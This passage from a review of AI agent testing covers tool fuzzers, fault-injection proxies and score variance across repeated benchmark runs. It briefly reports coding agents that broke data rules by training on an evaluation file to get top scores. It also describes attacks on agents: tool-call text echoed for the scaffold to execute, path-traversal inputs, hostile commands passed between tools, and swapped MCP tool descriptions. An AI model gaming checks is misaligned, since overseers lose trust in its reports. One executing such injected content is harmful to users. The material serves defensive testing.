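| Terminal | 21.5% | 25.4% | 19.7% | 30.4% |
| File toolkit | 22.2% | 30.1% | 31.9% | 33.4% |
| GitHub toolkit | 62.6% | 64.5% | – | 68.8% |

Rewriting the documentation with ToolFuzz's findings raised the score by 6 to 11 points over the original, but much of the gain came from the rewriting itself. The rewrite with the findings beat the best one without them by 5.0 points for the terminal, 1.5 for the file toolkit and 4.3 for GitHub. Even if every task in the benchmarks counted towards the scores, these gaps would equal only about ten, three and two tasks. Milev and colleagues give no margins of error, and with 54 tasks the margin on a single score is about 13 points either way.

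Besides the findings, the informed rewrite differed from the rewrite from documentation alone in its instructions, which told GPT-4o to add that the agent can call the tool several times to check the state of the files. This advice appears in the repaired description of the terminal tool, where the gain was largest, and it would probably help an agent with file tasks even if ToolFuzz had found no errors. To isolate the value of the findings, the researchers would have had to include the same advice in the instructions for both rewrites.

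A repair can also add new faults. The new PubMed documentation lists the fields an agent can search, but its example for papers from 2010 uses a field called "Date - Entry", which isn't on the list. The date a paper entered the database may also differ from its publication date.

### The standard of evidence for fuzzers

Experiments with conventional fuzzers had similar problems long before ToolFuzz. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, examined 32 papers on new fuzzers and found problems with the experiments in every one. In 17 of the papers, the researchers didn't report how many times they had run the fuzzer, and had probably run it only once.

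To find out whether this mattered, Klees and colleagues compared AFL with a newer version, AFLFast. On the small program *nm*, one run of AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one run of AFLFast found about 800. But over 30 runs of each, the median was about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast. A researcher who ran each fuzzer only once could have wrongly concluded that AFL was better.

The seeds and the length of the test also changed the result. With an empty file as the seed, AFLFast found a median of 1,239 crashing inputs in *nm*, but with a small valid file it found only 24. With another set of seeds, AFLFast was ahead of AFL after six hours and behind it after 24 hours.

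The number of crashing inputs was also a poor measure of the number of bugs. Klees and colleagues collected 57,142 inputs that crashed a program called *cxxfilt*, all counted as unique by AFL's method. They ran these inputs on later versions of the program to see which fix stopped each crash. Nine fixes stopped almost all of the crashes. AFLFast had found far more crashing inputs than AFL, but its lead in the number of bugs found was not statistically significant (p = 0.066).

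They recommend many runs (they used 30), a statistical test of the difference, several sets of seeds, at least 24 hours per run and a count of actual bugs. Few researchers have followed all of these recommendations. None of the studies surveyed in *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) used 30 runs. Schloegel and colleagues reviewed 150 papers from 2018 to 2023 and tried to reproduce results from eight of them, but could not fully confirm the claims.

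By this standard, the main strength of the ToolFuzz study is the hand check of flagged answers. However, Milev and colleagues report one set of counts for each method, with no repeated runs or statistical test. The differences among 41, 38 and 42 distinct errors could easily change in a second run. The gap between 622 and 15 real errors is too large for that, but these figures are counts of requests, not of faults in the documentation. Every request in a set of synonyms comes from the same template, and many templates may fail because of one missing detail, such as PubMed's date format. The 622 requests might therefore come from a few dozen faults or several hundred.

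### Repeating a finding when the tool is live

An input that crashes an ordinary program will usually crash the same version again, but many of the LangChain tools call live services, such as PubMed, DuckDuckGo and YouTube, whose content and behaviour change. Milev and colleagues say that their crash test has no false positives, and each error did occur. But a web request can fail because the service is down or has blocked a user who sent too many requests. These errors make up eight of ToolFuzz's 15 combinations on the LangChain tools, and a second team may not see them even with the same input. To see how an agent copes with a broken service, it is better to cause the fault on purpose, as WAREX does.

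The agent's randomness also makes failures hard to reproduce. If the agent makes the faulty call in 30 per cent of attempts, a second team that tries the request once will probably see nothing wrong. With five attempts, the team has an 83 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once.

For crashes, a team can separate these sources of variation by recording the exact input that reached the tool. Others can then send that input directly to the tool, without a model, to see whether it still fails. Measuring how often the agent produces the input requires repeated attempts. For wrong answers, a team would also have to save the service's responses, since others can't recreate the search results of a particular day.

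### Fuzzing MCP servers

Some later fuzzers test tools without an agent. In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) send inputs to the tools on MCP servers and look for security faults. They argue that a tool should never trust an input just because it came from a model. An attacker can ask a model to repeat text written as a tool call, and the scaffold may then execute the call. They reproduced this attack with six libraries for building agents.

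Like ToolFuzz, their fuzzer uses the documentation to decide what to test. A language model reads it and selects suitable checks from a fixed set of 74. If an input is a file path, for example, the fuzzer may try `../../etc/passwd`, which leads out of the tool's own folder to a system file. A program then checks which files the tool opened, or whether it accepted an input it should have rejected. This step uses no language model, so it avoids the further variation that ToolFuzz's plausibility check adds.

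Ananto and colleagues tested 273 servers, and the fuzzer reported 508 possible bugs on 147 of them. They checked these by hand, rejecting 103 as harmless and removing 152 duplicates, which left 253 bugs on 118 servers. In 173 of these, the tool copied hostile text into its output or log, which is usually less serious than the three bugs that let an attacker run commands. The servers' code contains 3,405 tools, but the fuzzer executed only about 1,500 in each of three full runs.

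These three runs come closer to the standard of Klees and colleagues than anything in the ToolFuzz study. Ananto and colleagues saved the language model's output and reused it, so only the fuzzer's random choices differed. The runs found 436, 428 and 427 possible bugs before anyone checked them by hand. Only 342 appeared in all three, so about a fifth of the possible bugs in each run were missing from at least one of the others. A second laboratory could therefore get a similar total but miss a particular bug on the list.

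The time limit was also far below the recommended 24 hours. The researchers tested most tools for 60 seconds, but on 34 servers they also ran the fuzzer for a day. Of the 253 bugs, 22 appeared only in these longer runs, 111 seconds to 70 minutes in. The other 239 servers probably have more bugs that take longer than 60 seconds to find.

Ananto and colleagues also ran ToolFuzz on the same 273 servers. It reported crashes in 200 tools and wrong answers in 114, affecting 237 distinct tools on 92 servers. This shows that ToolFuzz works outside LangChain, but it does not confirm the original error rates, because the researchers didn't check the wrong answers by hand and used a different model, GPT-4.1 mini. MCP servers also run as separate processes, so ToolFuzz could not trace how a tool's code handled an input and had to choose values by data type alone.

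Fuzzers can give different results on the same tool because their makers define bugs differently. According to Ananto and colleagues, the system presented in *VIPER-MCP* (2026) looks for a route in the code from an input to a dangerous operation, and an agent then rewrites requests until one reaches that operation. On a tool that runs scripts on a Mac, the agent had the tool read a system file, and the system counted this as a successful attack. Ananto and colleagues' own fuzzer ran the same tool more than 2,000 times without raising an alert, because the tool is meant to run scripts. Both results are valid, but a count of "vulnerable servers" depends on which rule the tester uses.

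Fuzzing an agent's tools can also damage the tester's computer. In tests by Ananto and colleagues, one server deleted files outside its own folder, another closed terminal sessions it had not opened, and a third started new processes without limit. They recommend running such fuzzers in a sandbox.

### Faults that one call can't reveal

ToolFuzz and the fuzzer of Ananto and colleagues test one tool at a time. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) looks for faults that appear when an agent passes the output of one tool to another. For example, one tool might fetch a web page containing a hostile command that a second tool then executes. The study found 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of 20 popular agent applications, and about 83 per cent of them required more than one tool. Each finding comes with the request, the record of tool calls and the evidence of harm. Another team would need these materials to check the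 finding, but the paper gives only the placeholder "xxx" for their location.

Even the documentation may change during a test. *Exposed by Design* (2026) presents a scanner that sends malformed messages to MCP servers on the public internet to see whether their error replies reveal internal details. The scanner also requests each server's list of tools twice, either 30 seconds apart or before and after calling a tool, and reports any change that the server did not announce. An operator could replace a harmless description with a hostile one this way. If an ordinary update came between two laboratories' tests, their agents would also have read different instructions, so a tester who reports a failure on a live server needs to save the documentation with it.

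## WAREX and other tests that make the environment fail

In WebArena and similar sandboxes, pages always load and tools always respond. Two laboratories could get the same score for an agent in such a sandbox and still not know how the agent would perform on a real network, where pages and tools sometimes fail. Even if each page has only a 1 per cent chance of failing to load, an agent that loads one page per step will meet at least one failure in about 9 per cent of nine-step tasks and 26 per cent of thirty-step tasks.

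Fault injection lets testers control when and how failures occur. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many failures are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to reproduce by waiting for them to happen. Engineers used fault injection on ordinary software long before agents existed. In chaos engineering, for example, they introduce controlled faults into a running service to check that it keeps working.

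### How WAREX breaks a website without changing it

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) presents a tool from Microsoft Research that adds faults to existing web benchmarks. The tool is a proxy, a program that sits between the agent's browser and the websites. It forwards each of the browser's requests to the site, then passes the response back unchanged, delays it, or replaces it with an error page or an altered version of the page. Because most web traffic is encrypted, the proxy keeps one encrypted connection to the browser and another to the site, and the tester has to install a certificate that makes the browser trust the proxy. The tester doesn't have to change the code of the agent or the benchmark, whereas DoomArena needs a gateway for each environment.

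Kara and colleagues tested three faults:

- Network error: the proxy waits 10 seconds and then shows an error page.
- Server error: the proxy returns error code 500, which means that something went wrong on the site's side.
- JavaScript delay: the proxy holds back the page's scripts for 10 seconds, so some buttons and images are missing or don't work.

A person would usually refresh the page in all three cases, and the researchers expected a good agent to do the same. They ran 660 WebArena tasks, leaving out the map, and all 112 tasks of REAL, which uses copies of sites such as Amazon and Uber. They also ran the 643 tasks of WebVoyager, which uses live sites. Each benchmark had its own agent, but all three agents used GPT-4o. In a further test, they added advice to the prompt to refresh the page after a temporary error.

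| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, with advice | Server error | Server error, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42% | 2% | 41% | 30% | 41% |

On WebArena, network errors cut the average attempt from 12.6 steps to 3.2, because the agent tended to report immediately that the task was impossible. Some WebArena tasks are impossible by design, so part of the remaining 3.7 per cent success rate may come from tasks where giving up was the correct answer.

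The WebVoyager agent goes to Google when it encounters an error. This worked fairly well when one site had a server error, but a network error reduced its score to almost nothing. Kara and colleagues suggest that the model assumed the whole internet connection was down. One paragraph of advice restored nearly the full score, so the agent could do the tasks but had a poor strategy for errors. On REAL, the advice changed the result by one task for network errors and two for server errors, which is too little to show whether it helped. For WebVoyager's server errors, the paper's text gives a gain of 0.25 per cent, but its table shows 11 points.

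The effect of the JavaScript delay depended on the software that controls the browser. Delays of more than five seconds hurt the WebArena and REAL agents, which use Playwright, while WebVoyager's agent, which uses Selenium, did worse only with delays of more than 30 seconds. This fault therefore probably tests the harness's waiting rules as well as the agent's judgement. The proxy can also insert hostile content, and GPT-4o clicked on a pop-up offering free bitcoin in 97 per cent of the REAL tasks.

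These drops may not apply to newer agents. With no faults introduced, the WebArena agent completed only 12.4 per cent of the tasks, while the best agents of 2026 complete more than 70 per cent and may handle errors better. Kara and colleagues also give no margins of error.

### Keeping the faults the same in the next run

WAREX users write a rule for when each fault occurs, which can be on the first visit to a certain page, on every third visit, or on a number of visits chosen at random. If the rule is "show an error the first time the agent opens the orders report", every agent that opens the report gets that error at the same point. The paper describes these rules but doesn't state which one produced the network and server errors in the table. A second team would need to know this to reproduce the results, because refreshing the page solves a fault that happens once but not one that happens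 on every visit.

Random faults can be repeatable too, if the tester fixes the seed, a number from which a program generates the same "random" sequence every time. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built a proxy of this kind for tools that use the Model Context Protocol. The seed and the agent's sequence of tool calls determine every fault, and the proxy logs each one. But if the agent makes an extra call in the second run, the later faults may affect different calls, so the run as a whole is not repeatable even though the fault schedule is. A second team can still use the log to check which faults its agent met.

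A fixed schedule of faults matters most when comparing two agents. Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, drew faults at random for each tool call. One agent, using ReAct, met 47 faults and recovered from 38. The other, which also reflected on its failures, met 52 and recovered from 35. The second agent did worse, but it also faced more faults. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) tries to give every method the same faults by computing a separate seed for each step of each task and reusing those seeds across methods. However, as the paper describes it, the seed also includes the method's name, which would give two methods different faults at the same step.

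A tester can also hold the model's output constant. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, saved 96 model responses and replayed them in 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. The faults included crashes after a tool had changed a record but before the scaffold had logged the change. Simple versions of the scaffold repeated the change in 117 of 200 trials where they tried again after a crash or received the same request twice. A version that kept a lasting record of its actions, and gave each an identifier that the tool could recognise, never repeated the change. Replaying saved responses isolates the scaffold's part in recovery, but it can't show how a model would have reacted to the fault.

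### AgentNoiseBench: faults in tools and in users' requests

WAREX's faults are usually easy to see, but a tool can also return half a list or a wrong figure, and a user's request can be unclear. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds five kinds of tool fault and five kinds of confusing request to two benchmarks of tool use, τ²-bench and VitaBench. It also adds the tool faults to sets of search questions. A language model writes each disturbance. The researchers adjusted its instructions until the disturbances lowered a strong agent's performance as much as possible while leaving the tasks solvable, and then used the same instructions for all 24 models. Each model tried each task four times.

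Accuracy fell by an average of 20.8 per cent in relative terms, so an agent that had completed 50 per cent of the tasks would complete about 40. GPT-5.2's accuracy on τ²-bench, for example, fell from 81 per cent to 61 with tool faults and to 72 with confusing requests. Tools that failed to return a valid response did the most harm. For most models, faults in the middle of a task did more harm than early or late ones.

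*AgentNoiseBench* concludes that agents are significantly more sensitive to tool faults than to confusing requests. The published scores support this on τ²-bench, where the average score across all models falls from 64 per cent to 42 with tool faults and to 56 with confusing requests. On VitaBench, the two averages are almost the same, at 32 and 33 per cent, down from 41.

Even with the same instructions for every model, agents can face different faults, because the disturbances depend on what the tools return, which varies with the calls each agent makes. The researchers chose disturbances because they were harmful, so the 20.8 per cent is not a forecast for everyday use.

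### SSCBench: did the agent have a chance to notice?

Agents often repeat a tool's wrong answer. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct facts in search results with plausible wrong ones, and 14 models gave the wrong answer in 68.0 per cent of cases on average. Even on questions they could answer correctly without a search, the rate was 56.4 per cent. The second figure is better evidence of too much trust, because the models had a reason to doubt those results. In many tests, an agent can find out that a tool is wrong only by looking something up, and the agent decides whether to do so.

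*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a test must show before anyone can claim that an agent relied on a fault despite evidence against it. In one of its cases, a customer asks to change a flight. The tool reports success, but the test has blocked the change, so the agent will see the old flight if it looks at the reservation again. The claim holds only if the agent has seen enough to refute the false report before it first uses the affected information, for instance by telling the customer that the flight has changed. The evidence must come from a source at least as reliable as the faulty reply, concern the same reservation, and be enough to contradict the report given what the agent already knows.

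The benchmark has 120 cases from τ-bench, 30 for each of four faults. For every case, He and colleagues had to find a sequence of permitted steps that would get an agent the evidence in time. They injected a fault only if the agent had first solved the same task without one, to rule out tasks that were too hard for it. The five models attempted a task with a planned fault 1,191 times, and the fault took effect in all but two of these runs.

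The table covers each model's first attempt at each case. "Relied on it" means the agent treated the false information as true.

| Fault | Relied on it | Saw the evidence before using the information | Saw it afterwards | Never saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return date too early | 149 of 149 | 149 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong type of payment | 89 of 150 | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong product option | 47 of 58 | 15 | 32 | 0 |
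| Change blocked but reported as successful | 101 of 141 | 17 | 27 | 57 |

With the first two faults, the evidence arrives in the same reply as the error, so every case meets the criterion. With the other two, the agent may have to look for the evidence, and 116 of the 148 attempts in which the agent relied on the fault (78 per cent) fail the criterion. These figures count attempts in one benchmark, so they don't show how many published fault-injection studies would fail.

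When the flight change was blocked, DeepSeek V4 Pro believed the false report in all 30 attempts, but it never saw the unchanged reservation. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the reservation in time in all 29 of its attempts and believed the report only once. DeepSeek therefore failed because it didn't check, rather than because it ignored what it found. Either failure would mislead a customer, but the remedies differ, and an agent that doesn't check may only need a reminder. When He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged four of the models to look at the reservation again, the number of attempts in which those models relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115.

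The timing also changed between repeated attempts. In 11 of 89 combinations of a case and a model, the evidence appeared before the agent first relied on the fault in one attempt, and afterwards or never in another. A second laboratory could therefore inject the same fault and mislead the same share of agents, but have more or less support for the claim that they ignored evidence. Checking the timing automatically would also be difficult, because the best automatic method that He and colleagues tried found the exact step at which an agent first relied on the fault in only 51 per cent of cases.

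### Faults nobody thought to inject

Most of these researchers wrote their own list of faults, but Iannillo and colleagues based theirs on reports of real problems. They used a language model to sort 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public projects by type of failure. They then injected each type of fault in the proportion found among the roughly 13,800 failures they could use. On 25 tasks, the average quality score fell by 60 per cent, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The fall was 67 per cent when they excluded the 12 per cent of attempts in which no fault reached the agent. A larger version of the same model did not cope better than a smaller one.

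A clean score can't show such a fall, or whether a simple change, such as advising the agent to refresh, would prevent it. The size of the fall also depends on which faults are on the list. In Iannillo and colleagues' mix, 91 per cent of the faults were permanent, so trying again would not help, and some tasks may have become impossible. They warn that public reports over-represent lasting, reproducible faults, and they treat the mix as a stress test. People also report only the problems they notice, so a tool that returns a wrong figure without an error message may never appear in the list.

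An agent that handles every fault on a list may still fail on one that is missing, or on two that happen together. Adding more faults to the list reduces this risk, but nobody can calculate how much risk remains, because nobody knows how often the missing faults occur. ToolFuzz can find some faults that the tester did not choose in advance, but only in tools the tester already has. Testers have to add the rest as they appear in real use.

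## Repeated runs: how far a score moves when nothing is changed

If a score drops after a tester injects a fault, the tester can attribute the drop to the fault only if it is larger than the score's ordinary variation. To measure that variation, the tester has to run the same agent on the same tasks several times without changing anything.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, of KTH in Stockholm, did this with coding agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which the agent has to fix a reported problem in a real software project and the scorer runs tests on the repaired code. They combined three models with two scaffolds and ran each of the six resulting agents ten times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 120 runs and 60,000 trajectories.

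### Ten runs of the same agent

Anyone can download the three models. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is the same model trained further on coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from Mistral. Of the two scaffolds, the researchers wrote nano-agent themselves and kept it minimal. R2E-Gym has more features, and DeepSWE's developers used it to train their model.

The table gives the mean score over ten runs and the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical run lies from the mean. The usual temperature is the one each model's developers suggest.

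| Model | Scaffold | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

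The best and worst of ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, depending on the agent and the temperature. At its usual temperature, Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym scored 21.4 per cent in one run and 26.4 per cent in another. A developer who got the first score before changing the agent and the second afterwards would report a five-point improvement, even if the change had no effect.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores more stable. The standard deviation stayed the same for two agents and rose for the other four, although with ten runs each the increases could be due to chance. It also lowered DeepSWE's score by 11 points with nano-agent and 15 with R2E-Gym. A tester who chooses temperature 0 to make a result repeatable may therefore measure a weaker agent whose score varies just as much.

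### Why the output changes at temperature 0

The output can change even at temperature 0 because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

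A chip divides such additions among many units that run at the same time, and the split depends on the hardware and on the number of requests in the same batch. Providers put requests from different customers into one batch, so another customer's request can change the last digits of a calculation and thereby change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen.

Lowering the temperature only delays the first difference between runs. With nano-agent, two runs of DeepSWE on the same task typically first differed at token 5 at the usual temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 9 and 32. These points all come very early in a trajectory, usually within the first 1 per cent.

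Bjarnason and colleagues trace one such case in a task from Django, a widely used library for building websites. The agent had to add a method to Django's Paginator class, which splits long lists into pages. In two runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one run continued with a plan to search for the Paginator class and the other with a plan to check Django's source code.

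In the first run, the agent then searched a single file, whose location the model had assumed, while in the second it searched the whole directory. The assumed file was the right one, but the first agent inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the code and failed the task. In the second run, the wider search led the agent to study the code's structure more carefully, and it put the method in the right place and passed. This pair of runs shows how a difference too small to notice can change an agent's later actions, but it can't prove that the wording at token 94 caused the failure, since the first agent could still have chosen the right place later.

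### How much variation chance allows

These ranges are large compared with the gaps between many published scores, but they are no larger than chance would produce. Suppose that every attempt is an independent draw, like the toss of a weighted coin. For an agent that completes a share p of N tasks on average, the standard deviation of the score is then at most

√(p(1 − p)/N)

For DeepSWE with R2E-Gym, this is √(0.344 × 0.656/500), or 2.1 percentage points. The score would vary that much only if the agent had the same 34.4 per cent chance of solving every task. In practice, it nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others, and those tasks add little variation. Chance alone could therefore explain the observed standard deviation of 1.5 points, without an unstable server, an incomplete reset or another special cause.

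The formula is useful because it needs only one run. From a score of 34 per cent on 500 tasks, a reader can calculate that the standard deviation between runs is at most 2.1 points, as long as the tasks don't affect each other. A team that measures a clearly larger standard deviation should look for something that affected many tasks in the same run, such as a tool that was down for an hour.

Bjarnason and colleagues expect variation to grow as tasks become longer, because early differences have more time to spread. Longer tasks may make the result on each task less predictable, but with 500 independent tasks the standard deviation of the score can't exceed about 2.2 points, which is its value when the agent has a 50% chance of success on each task.

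Ranges are harder to interpret than standard deviations because they grow with the number of runs. The best and worst of ten runs are on average about three standard deviations apart, and the best and worst of 23 runs nearly four.

### Succeeding once in five attempts, or every time

Two agents can have the same pass@1 and behave very differently when they repeat a task. Two other measures describe this. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the second, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. If a tester has made m attempts at each of N tasks and cᵢ of the attempts at task i succeeded, the estimates are

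pass@k = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = (1/N) Σᵢ C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. If the agent solved a task in eight of ten attempts, 56 of the 252 ways to choose five attempts contain only successes, so the task contributes 56/252, or 22 per cent, to pass^5. Only two attempts failed, so every choice of five contains at least one success, and the task contributes 100 per cent to pass@5.

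DeepSWE with R2E-Gym solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on a single attempt (pass@1), 52.9 per cent at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5 per cent on all five (pass^5). If every task had been equally hard, pass@5 would have been 88 per cent and pass^5 0.5 per cent, so much of the score reflects real differences between tasks. But the 37.4-point gap between pass@5 and pass^5 means that, on average, five attempts would include both successes and failures on more than a third of the tasks.

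In their introduction, Bjarnason and colleagues mention gaps of up to 24.9 points between best-case and worst-case performance. In the detailed results, however, 24.9 points is the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5, by Devstral-2 with R2E-Gym at temperature 0. The gap between the best and worst cases is wider, at 37.4 points for DeepSWE.

Other benchmarks are similarly unstable. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) gave five agents 108 professional tasks and ran each task five times. Depending on the agent, 18 to 46 per cent of tasks moved between failure, partial credit and success across runs.

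Which measure matters depends on the task. A programmer can let an agent try five times and keep a version that passes the tests, so pass@5 is relevant. For an agent that cancels customers' orders, one bad attempt in five may be unacceptable, so pass^5 is the better measure.

Even for the programmer, pass@5 is useful only if something can reliably recognise a good attempt. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. In 312 runs, ten programs broke the task's rules about data, for instance by training on a file meant only for evaluation. Those ten included the seven highest-scoring programs, so a user who kept the best result would often have picked one that broke the rules.

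### How many runs a comparison needs

Before comparing two agents, a tester can calculate how many runs each one needs. Let δ be the true difference between their scores and σ the standard deviation of a single run. Then

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ²

Using 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a difference between two equally good agents to 5 per cent, and using 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With σ at 1.5 points, the median in the study, and δ at 1 point, n is 2 × 7.84 × 2.25, or 35.3, so each agent needs 36 runs. Detecting a difference of 2 points takes only 9 runs per agent, because doubling the difference divides the number of runs by four.

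| True difference | Lowest σ in the study (0.7) | Median σ (1.5) | Highest σ (1.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

The smallest numbers are optimistic, because the formula treats σ as known and nobody can estimate it well from one or two runs.

A team that has only one run of each agent can still compare them task by task. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) recommend doing this with McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where the two agents had different results. Suppose a new agent scores 33 per cent on 500 tasks and the old one scores 31 per cent. The new agent solves 60 tasks that the old one fails, and fails 50 that the old one solves. The test statistic is (|60 − 50| − 1)²/(60 + 50), or 0.74, which gives p = 0.39, meaning that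 two equally good agents would produce a gap at least this large about 39 per cent of the time.

These methods deal only with random variation. A wrong reference answer, like those WebArena Verified corrected, affects every run in the same way, so more runs won't reveal it.

### LiveMCPBench: a scorer that rewrites its criteria

When the scorer is a language model, its verdicts can vary as well. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, an audit of four families of tool-use benchmarks, experts reviewed 496 tasks and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5 per cent). They disagreed most often on LiveMCPBench, on 29 of 95 tasks.

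The auditors then ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. Scores ranged from 57.9 per cent (55 tasks) to 76.8 per cent (73 tasks), with a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

The scorer writes a new list of key points for each task in every run, so the same work can get different verdicts if the list is strict in one run and lenient in the next. People also wrote steps for each task, but the scorer uses them only if it fails to produce its own list.

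The 18.9-point range reflects changes in the agent's behaviour as well as in the scoring, because the auditors repeated complete runs. They acknowledge that they did not separate the two. To do so, they would have had to save one set of trajectories and score it many times, first with fixed key points and then with new ones.

Much of the range also comes from the small number of tasks. Noise that causes a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would cause 3.4 points on 95. If task results are independent, the standard deviation on LiveMCPBench can be at most 4.7 points at its mean score of 69.4 per cent. The observed 5.4 is slightly higher, but an estimate from 23 runs is too rough to show that the true value is above this limit. If it is, something besides the rewritten key points must have affected many tasks in the same run, because random verdicts on separate tasks are subject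 to the same limit.

*MM-ToolSandBox* scored the same trajectories three times. The standard deviation was 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6. Over three complete runs, it was 1.21 for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi. The scorer therefore seems to add a noticeable share of the variation, but three runs are too few to say how much. For Kimi, scoring alone appears to vary more than the complete test, which is implausible because the complete test includes scoring.

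The auditors' remedy is a benchmark called Tool-Veritas. Programs check facts, such as whether the agent created a file, and a language model judges only things like the quality of a reply. The model can't overrule a failed check. Experts agreed with 401 of 420 verdicts, and in the other 19 the scorer was too strict. This is evidence that the scorer is accurate, though the tasks were different from those in the audit. Repeated runs would show whether the scores are also more stable.

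### ContractBench: controlling everything except the model

In *CONTRACTBENCH*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) instead removed as many sources of variation as they could. Their 33 tasks test whether an agent can use something from an online service before it expires and pass it on without changing it. In one task, the agent gets three download links that expire after 10, 30 and 60 seconds. Each download takes 8 seconds, so the agent has to start with the link that expires first.

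ContractBench uses a virtual clock, so time in the test doesn't depend on the speed of the machine. With a real clock, a slow computer could let a link expire before the agent could use it, and the score would partly depend on the computer's speed. A seed fixes every random element of a task, such as the content of the links. A program reads the log of the agent's requests to decide whether the agent succeeded. Each attempt also gets a trace hash, a checksum of its record, which lets another team check whether two attempts were identical.

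Wang and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, three times per task. In 86.6 per cent of the 733 model-task pairs with repeated attempts, every attempt had the same result. This figure somewhat overstates how repeatable the results are, because it includes models that failed every task and so had the same result each time. Among the stronger models, results varied on one of the 33 tasks for Claude Opus 4.6, three for GPT-5.2 and fifteen for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

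Eight of the 33 tasks contain 43 of the roughly 98 combinations that varied, or 44 per cent. That is a high share for a quarter of the benchmark, but it doesn't quite support the paper's claim that these eight account for most of the remaining variation and the other 25 are essentially deterministic. Many of the eight depend on timing, such as how long an agent waits after a service signals it to slow down. Wang and colleagues attribute the variation to the agents' choices because the clock and the scorer were fixed.

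Even with this much control, the total score still varies between runs, because each task is worth three points. Estimated from the three attempts per task, the standard deviation of a single run is about 1.7 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.0 for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Over three runs, Claude averaged 77.8 per cent and GPT-5.2 averaged 74.7, a gap that could be chance. Wang and colleagues point out that the virtual clock also makes the test less realistic, because real services have variable delays.

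### What intraclass correlation adds

The standard deviation of a score shrinks as a benchmark gets more tasks, so it doesn't show how predictable an agent is on any one of them. Mustahsan and colleagues propose a measure from psychology and medicine that does, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance between tasks, which is large if the agent succeeds much more often on some tasks than on others. The variance within tasks, σ_w², is large if the agent often gets different results on the same task. An ICC of 1 means the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given task. An ICC of 0 means all tasks are equally hard for it, and its results differ only by chance.

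Suppose two agents both complete 73 per cent of their tasks, one with an ICC of 0.66 and the other with 0.30. An agent with success rate p that has just succeeded at a task has a p + ICC × (1 − p) chance of succeeding at it again, which is 91 per cent for the first agent and 81 per cent for the second. On 500 tasks, their scores would have standard deviations of about 1.2 and 1.7 points, so the two agents would look much the same on a leaderboard.

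Mustahsan and colleagues measured the ICC on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning, web searches and other tools, using 64 attempts per question. At the hardest level, GPT-4o answered 6.6 per cent correctly with an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 answered 44.2 per cent correctly with an ICC of 0.63. They conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more capable.

GPT-5 was in one sense less consistent than GPT-4o, because its results on the same question varied more. The published figures give a variance within tasks of about 0.094 for GPT-5 and 0.044 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o failed almost every time, which left little room for variation of any kind. GPT-5's ICC was still higher because the variance between tasks rose even more, from 0.019 for GPT-4o to 0.160 for GPT-5. The ICC therefore depends on how hard the tasks are for the agent as well as on its consistency, so laboratories should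 publish the variance within tasks next to it, as Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend.

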